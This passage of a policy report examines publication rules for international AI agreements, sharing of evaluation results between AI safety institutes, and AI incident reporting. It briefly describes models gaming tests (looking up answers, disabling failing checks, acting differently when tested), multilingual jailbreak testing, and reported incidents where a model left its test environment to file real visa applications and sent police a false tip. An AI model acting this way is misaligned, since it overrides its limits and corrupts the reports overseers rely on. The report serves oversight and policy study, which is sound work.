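Most of those who voted that way would have opposed the deal anyway, and it survived in Congress. But secrecy gave them an argument that the deal's supporters could not answer. Later in September the agency outlined what had happened at Parchin, where Iranian staff had taken the samples while the agency monitored them. If Amano had been able to publish that outline in July, critics would have argued about whether the method was good enough, and outside experts could have helped settle that question.

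The American government was also defending a document that it did not control. Any government that relies on someone else's confidential arrangement faces this problem, and it should ask for a public summary before it signs. An AI agreement could easily create the same problem if the parties left the checking to an outside body with its own confidentiality rules.

### What the law requires governments to publish

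After the First World War, many people blamed secret treaties for causing it. Under the Covenant of the League of Nations, a treaty became binding only once a member had registered it. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter still requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat "as soon as possible", and the Secretariat publishes them. The penalty for not registering is weaker than under the Covenant. A party to an unregistered treaty may not invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

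*Obligation to Register Treaties and International Agreements with the United Nations* calls the UN's penalty for not registering a treaty a "milder sanction" than the League's, and says it is hard to see how anyone could encourage states to comply. UN organs have rarely if ever applied the penalty. In a 1994 dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court confirmed that an unregistered agreement is just as binding as a registered one. The penalty also has the least effect on the most secret agreements, since two governments that want to hide a treaty don't intend to argue about it in court.

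Article 102 does not cover non-binding instruments. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat* explains that registering a document does not make it a treaty if it was not one already. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding either. In the Qatar case, the Court treated the signed minutes of a meeting as a binding agreement, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to make one. Drafters who want an AI memorandum to be non-binding should therefore say so in the text.

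The US Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 after discovering that presidents had made military agreements abroad without its knowledge. The Act required the State Department to send Congress the text of every binding agreement that did not go to the Senate as a treaty. Bradley (2024) explains in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* that the Act had a large gap, because officials read it as excluding non-binding agreements. Bradley and two colleagues had pointed this out in 2020, after finding that the State Department had not even published most of the binding agreements made between 1989 and 2017.

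In 2022 Congress extended the Act to some non-binding instruments. The current text, in GovInfo's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, requires the State Department to send Congress new agreements every month and to publish them within about four months of their taking effect. A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of a congressional foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing.

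The Act deals with each kind of secrecy separately:

- Classified texts go to Congress, in a classified annex if necessary, but the State Department does not have to publish them.
- Side letters and annexes count as part of the text if the parties made them together with the main agreement, even on a different day.
- Technical annexes for a specific project need not be public if the agreement they belong to is.
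- Later implementing arrangements go to Congress within 30 days if one of the two committees asks for them.
- Non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are outside the Act entirely. Congress has no right to them under it.

The first four rules sensibly separate what Congress may see from what the public may see. The exemption for defence and intelligence allows instruments to be withheld from both. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, updated in September 2026, reports that some legal scholars think the exemption may keep a considerable number of instruments from view.

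In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires ministers to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. The act defines a treaty as an agreement binding under international law, so a non-binding memorandum does not have to go before Parliament, however important it is. In 2022 the government used a memorandum to agree to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, and a House of Lords committee complained that ministers had avoided parliamentary scrutiny by doing so. A year later, after losing in the Supreme Court, the government signed a treaty with Rwanda, which Parliament was able to examine.

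### How AI agreements escape these rules

Most AI safety agreements are non-binding, so Article 102 and the British procedure do not apply to them. The agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation may be an exception. China promoted it and 29 countries signed it in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). A text that founds an intergovernmental organisation is normally a treaty, and if this one is, its members will have to register it once it enters into force.

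Governments have reasons other than secrecy to prefer memoranda. Hollis (2026) points out in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that officials can conclude them faster, usually end them at once and break them without legal penalty. AI changes quickly enough to make all three attractive. A government that chooses a memorandum may not be trying to hide anything, but the choice makes it easier to hide things later.

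The American Act can cover AI agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI under it. The Act could in principle also cover a testing memorandum signed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the Commerce Department and so has no defence or intelligence exemption of its own. A memorandum on the same subject between the NSA and its British counterpart would be exempt. If the US government moves AI testing into its security agencies, it may therefore also remove its testing agreements from Congress's view.

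For the agreements that remain, the agency that signed one decides whether its impact on foreign policy is significant. Under State Department regulations, the factors it considers include how important the instrument is to relations with the other country and whether Congress or the public takes an interest. Two officials could reasonably reach different answers about an exchange of AI test results. A committee can override the agency's decision by asking for the text, as its senior Democrat did in April 2025 to obtain the American arrangements with El Salvador on detaining deported migrants. But a committee can only ask for an instrument it knows about, and the administration had already announced the arrangements with El Salvador.

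The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, checked how well the Act was working. Its *International Commitments* (2026) counted 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. The department published only about half on time, including an estimated 78 percent of non-binding instruments but 38 percent of binding agreements.

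These figures cover only what agencies reported. Each month the State Department asks agencies to send in any qualifying instruments, but it does not ask them to confirm that they have reported them all. GAO recommended that it do so, and the department refused, so nobody knows how many instruments are missing. One of the monthly lists, the State Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026), has twelve entries, mostly on health and on sending migrants to third countries, and none specifically about AI. There may have been no AI agreement to report that month, or an agency may have judged one too minor to send in.

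Outsiders may soon have more power to press for publication. The publisher of *Lawfare*, an online magazine on national security law, is suing the State Department over late and missing texts. In August 2026 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, reasoning that the Act gives the public a right to the information. The suit can help only with instruments the Act covers. For other instruments, people must rely on freedom of information law or a government's willingness to publish.

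### What four AI agreements reveal

Governments have made very different choices about what to publish. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the "key elements" of its 2024 memorandum on AI safety with the United States. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* gives the full text of the technology deal that the two countries signed in September 2025. Britain announced its cooperation with Norway in a press release, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work.

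| Agreement | What is public | What a reader cannot learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK–US memorandum on AI safety, 2024 | Summary | How long it lasts, how to end it, and whether one institute may pass on what the other tells it |
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 | Full text | Whether it is in operation, and how it fits with the 2024 memorandum |
| UK–Norway statement of intent, 2026 | Press release | Whether officials have also made working arrangements that they have not published |
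| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, 2026 | Announcements | What counts as human control, and whether the two sides wrote anything down |

According to the 2024 summary of an agreement between Britain and the United States, the two countries' institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws and to contracts. If an AI company lets an institute test its model on condition that the results stay there, the promise to share would have little effect for that model. The summary does not specify which contracts it means, and the Case-Zablocki Act, which covers international agreements, would not cover a contract between an American institute and an American company.

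The 2025 text is more precise about its status. It creates no legal obligations and commits no money, and if the two sides can't agree on an end date, it lapses 180 days after one of them gives notice. It takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on a separate economic deal, so readers can't tell from the text whether it has started. Its only clause on AI testing mentions best practices, a better understanding of the most advanced models and exchanges of staff, but doesn't explicitly mention sharing test results. Readers can confirm that omission because the full text is public, but they can't tell whether a subject missing from the 2024 summary is also missing from the memorandum.

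The Norwegian statement covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. This statement of intent may well be the whole agreement, but officials are more likely to make further private arrangements on defence than on the other subjects. Adding a sentence that says whether any such arrangements exist would harm neither government.

The understanding between Trump and Xi leaves the most room for dispute, because each government can later describe it as it likes. The US–China incident channel has the same weakness, because the two governments announced it in separate statements. If the leaders agreed on military AI only orally, American law may not require a written record. The Case-Zablocki Act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it has no such explicit rule for non-binding ones. Robert Kennedy's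 promise about the missiles in Turkey was also oral, and when the Soviet ambassador brought him a letter setting out the terms, he gave it back.

### Which clauses to publish

A clause should be public by default if it tells people what the parties have promised, or helps them judge whether the parties are likely to keep their word. For an AI agreement that means publishing:

- who the parties are, what the agreement is for and whether it is binding
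- what each party will do, including any limit that companies have to follow
- what kinds of information the parties will exchange, who may receive it and whether they may pass it on
- how the parties will check compliance, in outline
- when the agreement starts, how long it lasts and how a party can leave
- the existence and subject of every annex and implementing arrangement

The published terms should include the rules on confidentiality, but not the information those rules protect. A company deciding whether to hand over a model wants to know who will see the results, and publishing that tells an attacker almost nothing.

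Governments should keep a clause secret only if publishing it would help someone do harm, for example by attacking a system, evading an inspection or copying protected technology, and if publishing only a summary would not prevent that harm. Test prompts, the addresses of secure facilities and inspection dates will usually qualify. Wanting to avoid embarrassment or a vote is not a valid reason for secrecy.

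If the parties withhold a clause, they should put it in an annex that the public text mentions, show it in confidence to a committee of each legislature, and set a date to review it. Some governments will refuse to sign on these terms. The next best option is then a short summary that both sides have approved, which is much better than two national accounts that may not match.

Keeping the existence of a promise secret, as in 1962, needs a far stronger justification. A government should do so only when publicity would worsen an immediate danger, the promise will end within months, and the other side can see for itself whether it has been honoured. The government should also set a date for telling the public. Until then, it can decline to comment but should not deny that the promise exists. A secret promise to limit AI would usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

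Britain and the United States could apply the rule to their 2024 memorandum now. Nothing in the published summary suggests that the full text would help an attacker, and if a passage would, they could withhold it and say so. The clause on sharing information is the most important to publish in full, because AI companies and other governments need to know who may see a test result.

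## Who should see evaluation results

A promise to share evaluation results does not settle which results go to whom. An institute that has tested a model holds at least six different things:

- the method, meaning what the testers wanted to measure, which version of the model they used and how they scored its answers
- the headline score, such as "31 of 50 tasks solved"
- the test questions and their correct answers
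- the elicitation techniques, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that got the model to do its best
- the transcripts, which record everything the model received and wrote
- any unfixed weakness that the testers found, such as a prompt that still defeats the model's safeguards

Each of these carries its own risks, so the five questions for deciding on secrecy need a separate answer for each.

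| Part | Who can use it | If it leaks | If no outsider can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Other evaluators, regulators, buyers | Little harm, as long as it leaves out exact prompts | The institute may measure the wrong thing without noticing |
| Headline score | The public, legislators, buyers | Before release, competitors learn how strong the coming model is | People have to trust a number that may be several points off |
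| Test questions | Other evaluators | Later models learn the answers, and some questions teach people how to do harm | Wrong answer keys and badly chosen questions survive |
| Elicitation techniques | The developer, other evaluators | Rivals get more out of their own models, and attackers get more out of this one | A low score may only mean that the testers gave up early |
| Transcripts | The developer, other evaluators | Readers get the questions, the techniques and any dangerous answers at once | Cheating and software faults pass for real results |
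| Unfixed weakness | Whoever can repair it | Attackers use it | The owner can declare it fixed when it is not |

Deciding who should see the transcripts is hardest, because they contain most of the other parts of the results. They are also the best evidence that a score is real, since an average score does not show how the model behaved. The Network's best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), lists ways a model can score well without solving the task, such as looking up the answers online, switching off a check that it is failing, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test.

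An institute can let outsiders check transcripts without releasing them. It could invite a reviewer to read them on its premises, or hand over a sample with the working attack steps removed. The reviewer should choose the sample at random, since the institute could choose flattering examples.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the industry ministry ISED, Canada's institute sorts the readers of an evaluation into three groups: the public, "trusted actors" such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developer. Evaluators would send methods for breaking through safeguards over secure channels to the developer and to institutes in the Network, and would give the public a general description. For dangerous question sets, they would publish how they built and checked the questions, perhaps with a few made-up examples. They would also disclose their relationship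 with the developer, which helps readers judge the result without helping attackers.

Trusted actors can include researchers from outside a country's own institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists five outside organisations whose researchers Australia drew on for one of the Network's joint tests, including a university institute and a security company. That was sensible for a test of this kind, but a government that shares a sensitive file with Australia should ask who will have access to it.

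### How published questions lose their value

A model that has seen published test questions during training can recall the answers instead of working them out, which can make its score badly misleading.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, and a test has 100 of them. If the model has memorised 30, it will get those right plus about 42 of the other 70, for a score of about 72. A later model with the same ability that has memorised 80 will score about 92. Anyone who plots the two scores will see what looks like rapid progress.

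Testers can detect memorisation by keeping some questions secret. If the institute had published only the 30 memorised questions, the first model would score 100% on them and 60% on the rest, and the gap would show how much it had memorised. Some testers also put a distinctive string of characters, called a canary string, in the published file. Developers can then filter the file out of their training data, and testers can check whether a model recognises the string. This method relies on developers to filter carefully, and copies of the questions may circulate without the string.

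ISED Canada would withhold a large proportion of each test, because a developer can use even a small published part to generate thousands of similar practice questions. Evaluators have not agreed on how large the proportion should be. If an institute publishes nothing, however, outsiders cannot find errors in the answer key. An institute could avoid both problems by releasing a batch of questions each year as it replaces them, so that outsiders always have recent questions to inspect.

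Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, a test can no longer distinguish between them, even if none of its questions have leaked. There is then little reason to keep it secret.

### Why nobody can reproduce a bare verdict

In the Network's first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They used three public tests, covering school maths problems, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, and already knew that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

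On the maths test, the American team measured a score of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams had used the same general way of prompting, and two had used identical worked examples (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They found the cause of the differences only after sharing their code and output logs and reading the transcripts together. Their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways and allowed different amounts of space for its reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

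The reading test produced a larger gap, though no team had made a mistake. The American team got a score of 82.7 after telling the model to reason step by step and spending extra time improving its instructions. The Singaporean and British teams used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. If a government had restricted any model that scored above 80, only the American result would have triggered the restriction.

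A score therefore depends on both the model and how it was tested. If the three institutes had exchanged only their conclusions, they could have argued for months over which was right. On a dangerous test, such a disagreement could be much harder to resolve, because the institutes would be most reluctant to share the code, logs and transcripts that would settle it.

Chance also makes scores uncertain. ISED Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its real success rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so a competitor that scores 87 may be no better. An institute can publish that range at no risk, and should include it whenever it publishes a score.

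### What the Network has published

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second joint test, which checked whether a model that behaves safely in English also does so in other languages. The Network presented the first lessons in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards). Members translated the prompts or checked machine translations. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages, and a third model judged whether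 each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language checked the third model's judgements and overruled those they disagreed with.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15%. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions, which an automatic judge can easily mistake for a refusal. These findings are only indicative, because the team ran most tests only once and had few human reviewers for most languages.

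Vij and colleagues published the test questions and the guidance for the human reviewers, but they did not say which model got which score. More than 80% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with more than 60% of the other's, and a company choosing between the two would want to know which scored higher. The secrecy also offers little protection, because both models and the questions are available to anyone who wants to repeat the test. They also report that one model officially supports many languages and the other only English, a clue that readers can look up in the developers' documentation.

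The Network made the opposite choice for a cybersecurity test. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names the model, Mistral Large, but gives no scores. Britain tested the model on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on an internal French set of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. France therefore let at least one partner use unpublished questions, so members can share such material when they want to.

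A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The tests dealt with fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants.

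In the first two exercises, the institutes avoided the most difficult confidentiality problems by using models that anyone could download, so no developer had to trust nine foreign governments with an unreleased product. These exercises show that the institutes can work together and find each other's errors, but they provide little evidence about whether members would share a worrying result from a confidential test.

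The best-practice document of July 2026 has a similar gap. NAAIMES explains in it that detailed records let "others" judge whether a test was fair, but does not say who they are. The advice on what to record is thorough. Evaluators are told to keep full logs, note the exact model version, and write down every setting they tried and rejected while improving the prompts. They are also told to tune the prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another, typically the remaining 20 to 30%, because tuning and scoring on the same questions gives a misleading result.

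The document covers automated tests of what models know and can do. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. Most of the secrets worth protecting come from the excluded work. The Canadian essay fills part of the gap, but it is one institute's proposal. According to UK AISI, the members will next look for common practices for testing agents. That would be a good time to agree on who may read the logs.

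### A framework for sharing between institutes

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposed a simple way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the rest of the Network. The institutes would first ask whether sharing would do any good, for example by building trust or helping other institutes to improve. If so, they would then ask whether the information could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked, and whether it includes a company's sensitive material.

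If both answers are no, the institute shares the information. If either is yes, it withholds the information from the Network, though it may still tell a trusted ally. When the answer is unclear, it decides case by case.

| Category | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Share ("No Brainers") | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of incidents |
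| Decide case by case ("Gray Area") | Early research, forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, test results once the model is on the market |
| Withhold from the Network ("High Trust") | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The framework is quick to use and accounts for timing. A pre-release test result moves from "withhold" to "decide case by case" on the day the model comes out, so officials have an obvious date to review the decision.

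The framework works less well on the six parts of an evaluation. The outline of the method is easy to share. Test questions and elicitation techniques count as detailed methods. For those, the advice is to decide according to domestic priorities, which is roughly what an official would have done without the framework. Transcripts are not on the framework's list, but they would often fail one of its two questions.

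The framework's main flaw is that it uses the benefit of sharing only to decide whether to ask the other questions. After that, no benefit can outweigh a "yes". For example, the institute withholds an unfixed weakness in a model because a leak would endanger security, even though a partner whose hospitals use the model may urgently need a warning. Thurnherr allows for less detailed versions of cyber incident reports, and the institute could send a less detailed warning in the same way. The framework would be better if officials always asked whether they could share a partial version.

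Thurnherr also makes the less familiar argument that sharing everything may lead institutes to rely on the same methods and make the same mistakes. The 2024 maths test supports this. The three teams noticed a fault only because they had written their programs separately. If Singapore had received the American code, there would have been no odd score to investigate. Institutes may therefore learn more by running a test independently before comparing notes.

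Thurnherr expected the framework to need frequent changes, partly because the British and American institutes might lose their privileged access to models. The British institute lost that access in September 2026.

### The dispute over American models

The UK AI Security Institute had tested many leading models before release with the developers' consent, though no law required the American companies to provide them. Earlier in 2026, the US government had temporarily stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

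In September, Anthropic did not give the British institute its new model, Mythos 5.1. It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. On 22 September Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the news as the institute's second setback in a month, after the loss of Mythos 5.1.

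On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers may now give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, repeated the claim, but neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives had answered Reuters by then. The report did not say that developers had already given Britain access.

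A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay. If a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations, the operators will want to repair them before more people can use the model. Each extra group of testers also adds some risk that the model will be stolen.

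The same official also said the policy existed "because they're American companies", a reason that has nothing to do with security and would apply equally to a model that was bad at hacking. Britain uses much of the same software as the United States, so its operators need a head start for the same reason American operators do.

Britain mainly lost time with the model before its release, when the developer can still change safeguards easily and British agencies can prepare for what the model can do. After release, the institute can buy access like any other customer, but so can attackers. The rest of the Network also loses when one of its most experienced institutes cannot see a model. Even the American side loses an independent check, which proved useful in the 2024 maths test.

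The 2024 memorandum between the two countries' institutes did not protect Britain, because it was not legally binding and covered only the institutes, whereas the request went to the companies. A better arrangement would give American agencies exclusive access to each model for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, and then give the British institute access before release. If American testers found something serious, they could ask for more time and say when it would end. This would meet the security concern, and Britain would not have to learn about the policy from Politico.

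### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, four weeks after the reported reversal, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers. Most participants joined by video. The resulting text, which some governments call the Paris Declaration and others call the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, covers evaluation, developers' responsibilities, and warnings about serious incidents.

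The number of signatories differs between lists. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and describes the declaration as still open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but only the Canadian one includes Sakana AI.

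The two texts also differ slightly. Both call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Dutch version adds "verification", a significant word in an agreement about safety. Neither government explains the difference.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, though Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked force. It sets no shared limits on risk, and Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, points out that it is unclear how anyone will enforce its promises. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, so the declaration covers two of the most important developers even though their government did not join.

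The signatories agree "to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They also plan a shared public collection that "could" contain protocols for attacking models, testing tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Developers separately promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

This promise to publish goes further than the Network's founding statement, in which members planned to share results with each other "as appropriate". Companies have made the promise too. A common format would also help readers, since most evaluation reports are hard to compare.

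### Who decides what is sensitive

The declaration does not define "non-sensitive" or name anyone to judge what qualifies, so by default whoever ran the test will decide. A company could withhold a bad score as commercially sensitive without technically breaking the promise. Honest people could also easily disagree about what is sensitive, as the planned collection shows. Canada signed a text that suggests publishing protocols for attacking models, but its own institute would withhold any part that could help an attacker.

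Three parties have a reasonable claim to decide who sees the results. The developer knows which details are trade secrets, but it gains from hiding poor results. A security agency knows what attackers could use, but it loses nothing by keeping too much secret. The institute that ran the test understands it best and has the most to gain from publishing good work. However, if the institute depends on voluntary access, it may be lenient with a company whose next model it wants to see.

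None of them should have a general veto. A better rule would limit each party to the subject it knows:

- The developer may object to the release of a trade secret, such as a training method.
- The security agency may object if it can describe who would misuse the information and how.
- The institute decides everything else, and publishes if no one has objected within ten working days.
- Once the model is on sale, nobody may block the headline score.

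The institute should also list what it left out and give which of these grounds applied to each item. An attacker learns very little from a statement like "We withheld the prompts because they still work", but readers can use it to tell whether the institute was being cautious or avoiding embarrassment.

Where access is voluntary, a developer who cannot veto publication may refuse to hand over its next model. That risk is the reason to agree on the publication rule before testing begins, when neither side knows the results. A company that accepts the rule in advance would have to break its word to suppress a result. The Paris signatories could write the rule into the terms of their shared collection, and the companies among them would find it awkward to refuse.

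### Sorting one test into three versions

Suppose the institutes of two countries jointly test an unreleased model from a company in one of those countries. They switch off its safeguards and give it 50 private hacking tasks on an isolated copy of a company network. The model solves 31, up from 14 for the company's previous model.

The testers then switch the safeguards back on and find a series of prompts that gets the model to help with an attack in nine of ten attempts. During one task, the model also finds a real, previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program that many hospitals use.

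The two institutes could divide what they have as follows.

| Part | Public summary | Version for partner institutes | Restricted file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Purpose, types of task, model version, number of attempts | The same, with settings and scoring code | Complete set-up |
| Headline score | 31 of 50, with the range of uncertainty and the earlier model's score | Scores for each type of task | Result of every attempt |
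| Test questions | A few made-up examples | A description of each task and how the testers checked it | All 50 tasks and solutions |
| Elicitation techniques | How much effort the testers made | General techniques and how much each one helped | Exact prompts and tools |
| Transcripts | None | A random sample without working attack steps | All of them |
| Safeguard weakness | That it exists and that the developer knows | How serious it is and when to expect a repair | The prompts that work |
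| Software flaw | Nothing until an update is available | A warning to expect an urgent update for hospital systems | Full technical details |

A legislator or a hospital can use the public summary to make a decision without seeing the prompts. The model solved 31 of 50 tasks, so its real success rate is probably between 48% and 74%. The range for the earlier model is 17% to 42%. Because the ranges do not overlap, the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

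Partner institutes get enough information to find errors like those the three teams found in 2024, but not enough to repeat the whole test. A partner that doubts the score can write its own tasks of the same types and compare results, which is a stronger check than running the same code again. Under originator control, the two testing institutes would decide whether a partner may pass its version to anyone else.

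Only the two testing institutes need the whole restricted file. The AI developer should get the prompts that defeat its safeguards and the accompanying transcripts, but not the 50 tasks, because it is the party best placed to train a model on them, even by accident. The company that makes the file-transfer program needs only the details of the flaw in its program. It may never have heard of the test, so the institutes have to find the right person there and contact them straight away.

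Before publishing, the institutes should ask someone who did not work on the test to guess the missing details from the public summary. If the summary mentioned "a flaw in file-transfer software", an attacker would know where to look, so the summary omits the flaw for now. The institutes should check the sample tasks in the same way.

Each version should also change over time. Until the model is released, only the two institutes, the developer and any partner that has agreed to keep the score confidential should see it. The public summary comes out on release day. If the developer has not repaired the safeguards by then, the institutes should tell partners before the launch, and the summary should state plainly that the weakness remains. Once hospitals have had time to install the software update, the institutes can publish an account of the flaw and how the model found it. The prompts can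 go to partners after the testers have confirmed that the developer's repair to the safeguards works. The 50 tasks stay private until the institutes replace them.

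## Who should be told about AI incidents

AI incidents are unplanned, unlike evaluations, where an institute can decide who will see the results before testing starts. The company responsible may not find out until months after the event. It then has to decide whether the event counts as an incident, warn the people affected, notify its own government and eventually tell the public. Its government has to decide which other governments to tell.

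### Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026

During tests in May and August 2026, an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In July, an Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

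| | Visa forms | Murder tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model acted | May (1 form), August (19 forms) | July |
| Anthropic noticed | Late September | Late September |
| Anthropic told the recipient | 8 October | Early October |
| Anthropic told the public | 9 October | 9 October |

Neither mistake did lasting harm. The State Department processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The police had marked the tip as spam, but if they had taken it seriously, detectives could have spent two months on it before anyone told them to stop.

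The delay also allowed the problem to recur. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. If it had noticed the first visa form in May and suspended access then, it would probably have prevented the other 19 forms, and perhaps the murder tip.

The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic told them within about two weeks of noticing it, so most of the delay came before the company noticed. Most legal deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, and such a deadline would have made little difference here. Incident reports should therefore state both when an incident began and when the company noticed it, so that regulators can see which companies are slow to notice.

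### Deciding what counts

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the NSA and CISA (which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It contains the US government's working definition of a "control incident", an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

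If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the three agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not class the event as primarily a control incident. The White House wants companies to report those cases too. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has asked the defence undersecretary Emil Michael to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

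The press release from NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the full definition does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers, that is a control incident under the full definition, but arguably not under the press release. An international agreement should use the full definition because it covers such cases, which give the earliest warning.

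California's law on advanced AI, usually called SB 53, covers much less. Its "critical safety incidents" fall into four groups:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

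The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", meaning death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Anthropic's visa forms would probably not qualify under either law, but they led the White House to demand that every AI company report its incidents.

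Both laws also leave out near-misses. The aviation industry learned to value them after December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

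A rule requiring companies to report every near-miss would soon overwhelm the people who read the reports. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and one task in 100,000 ends in a near-miss, that company alone would send 3,650 reports a year. Governments therefore need a severity scale to sort the reports. The three US agencies ask companies to score severity themselves and list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two companies could score the same event very differently.

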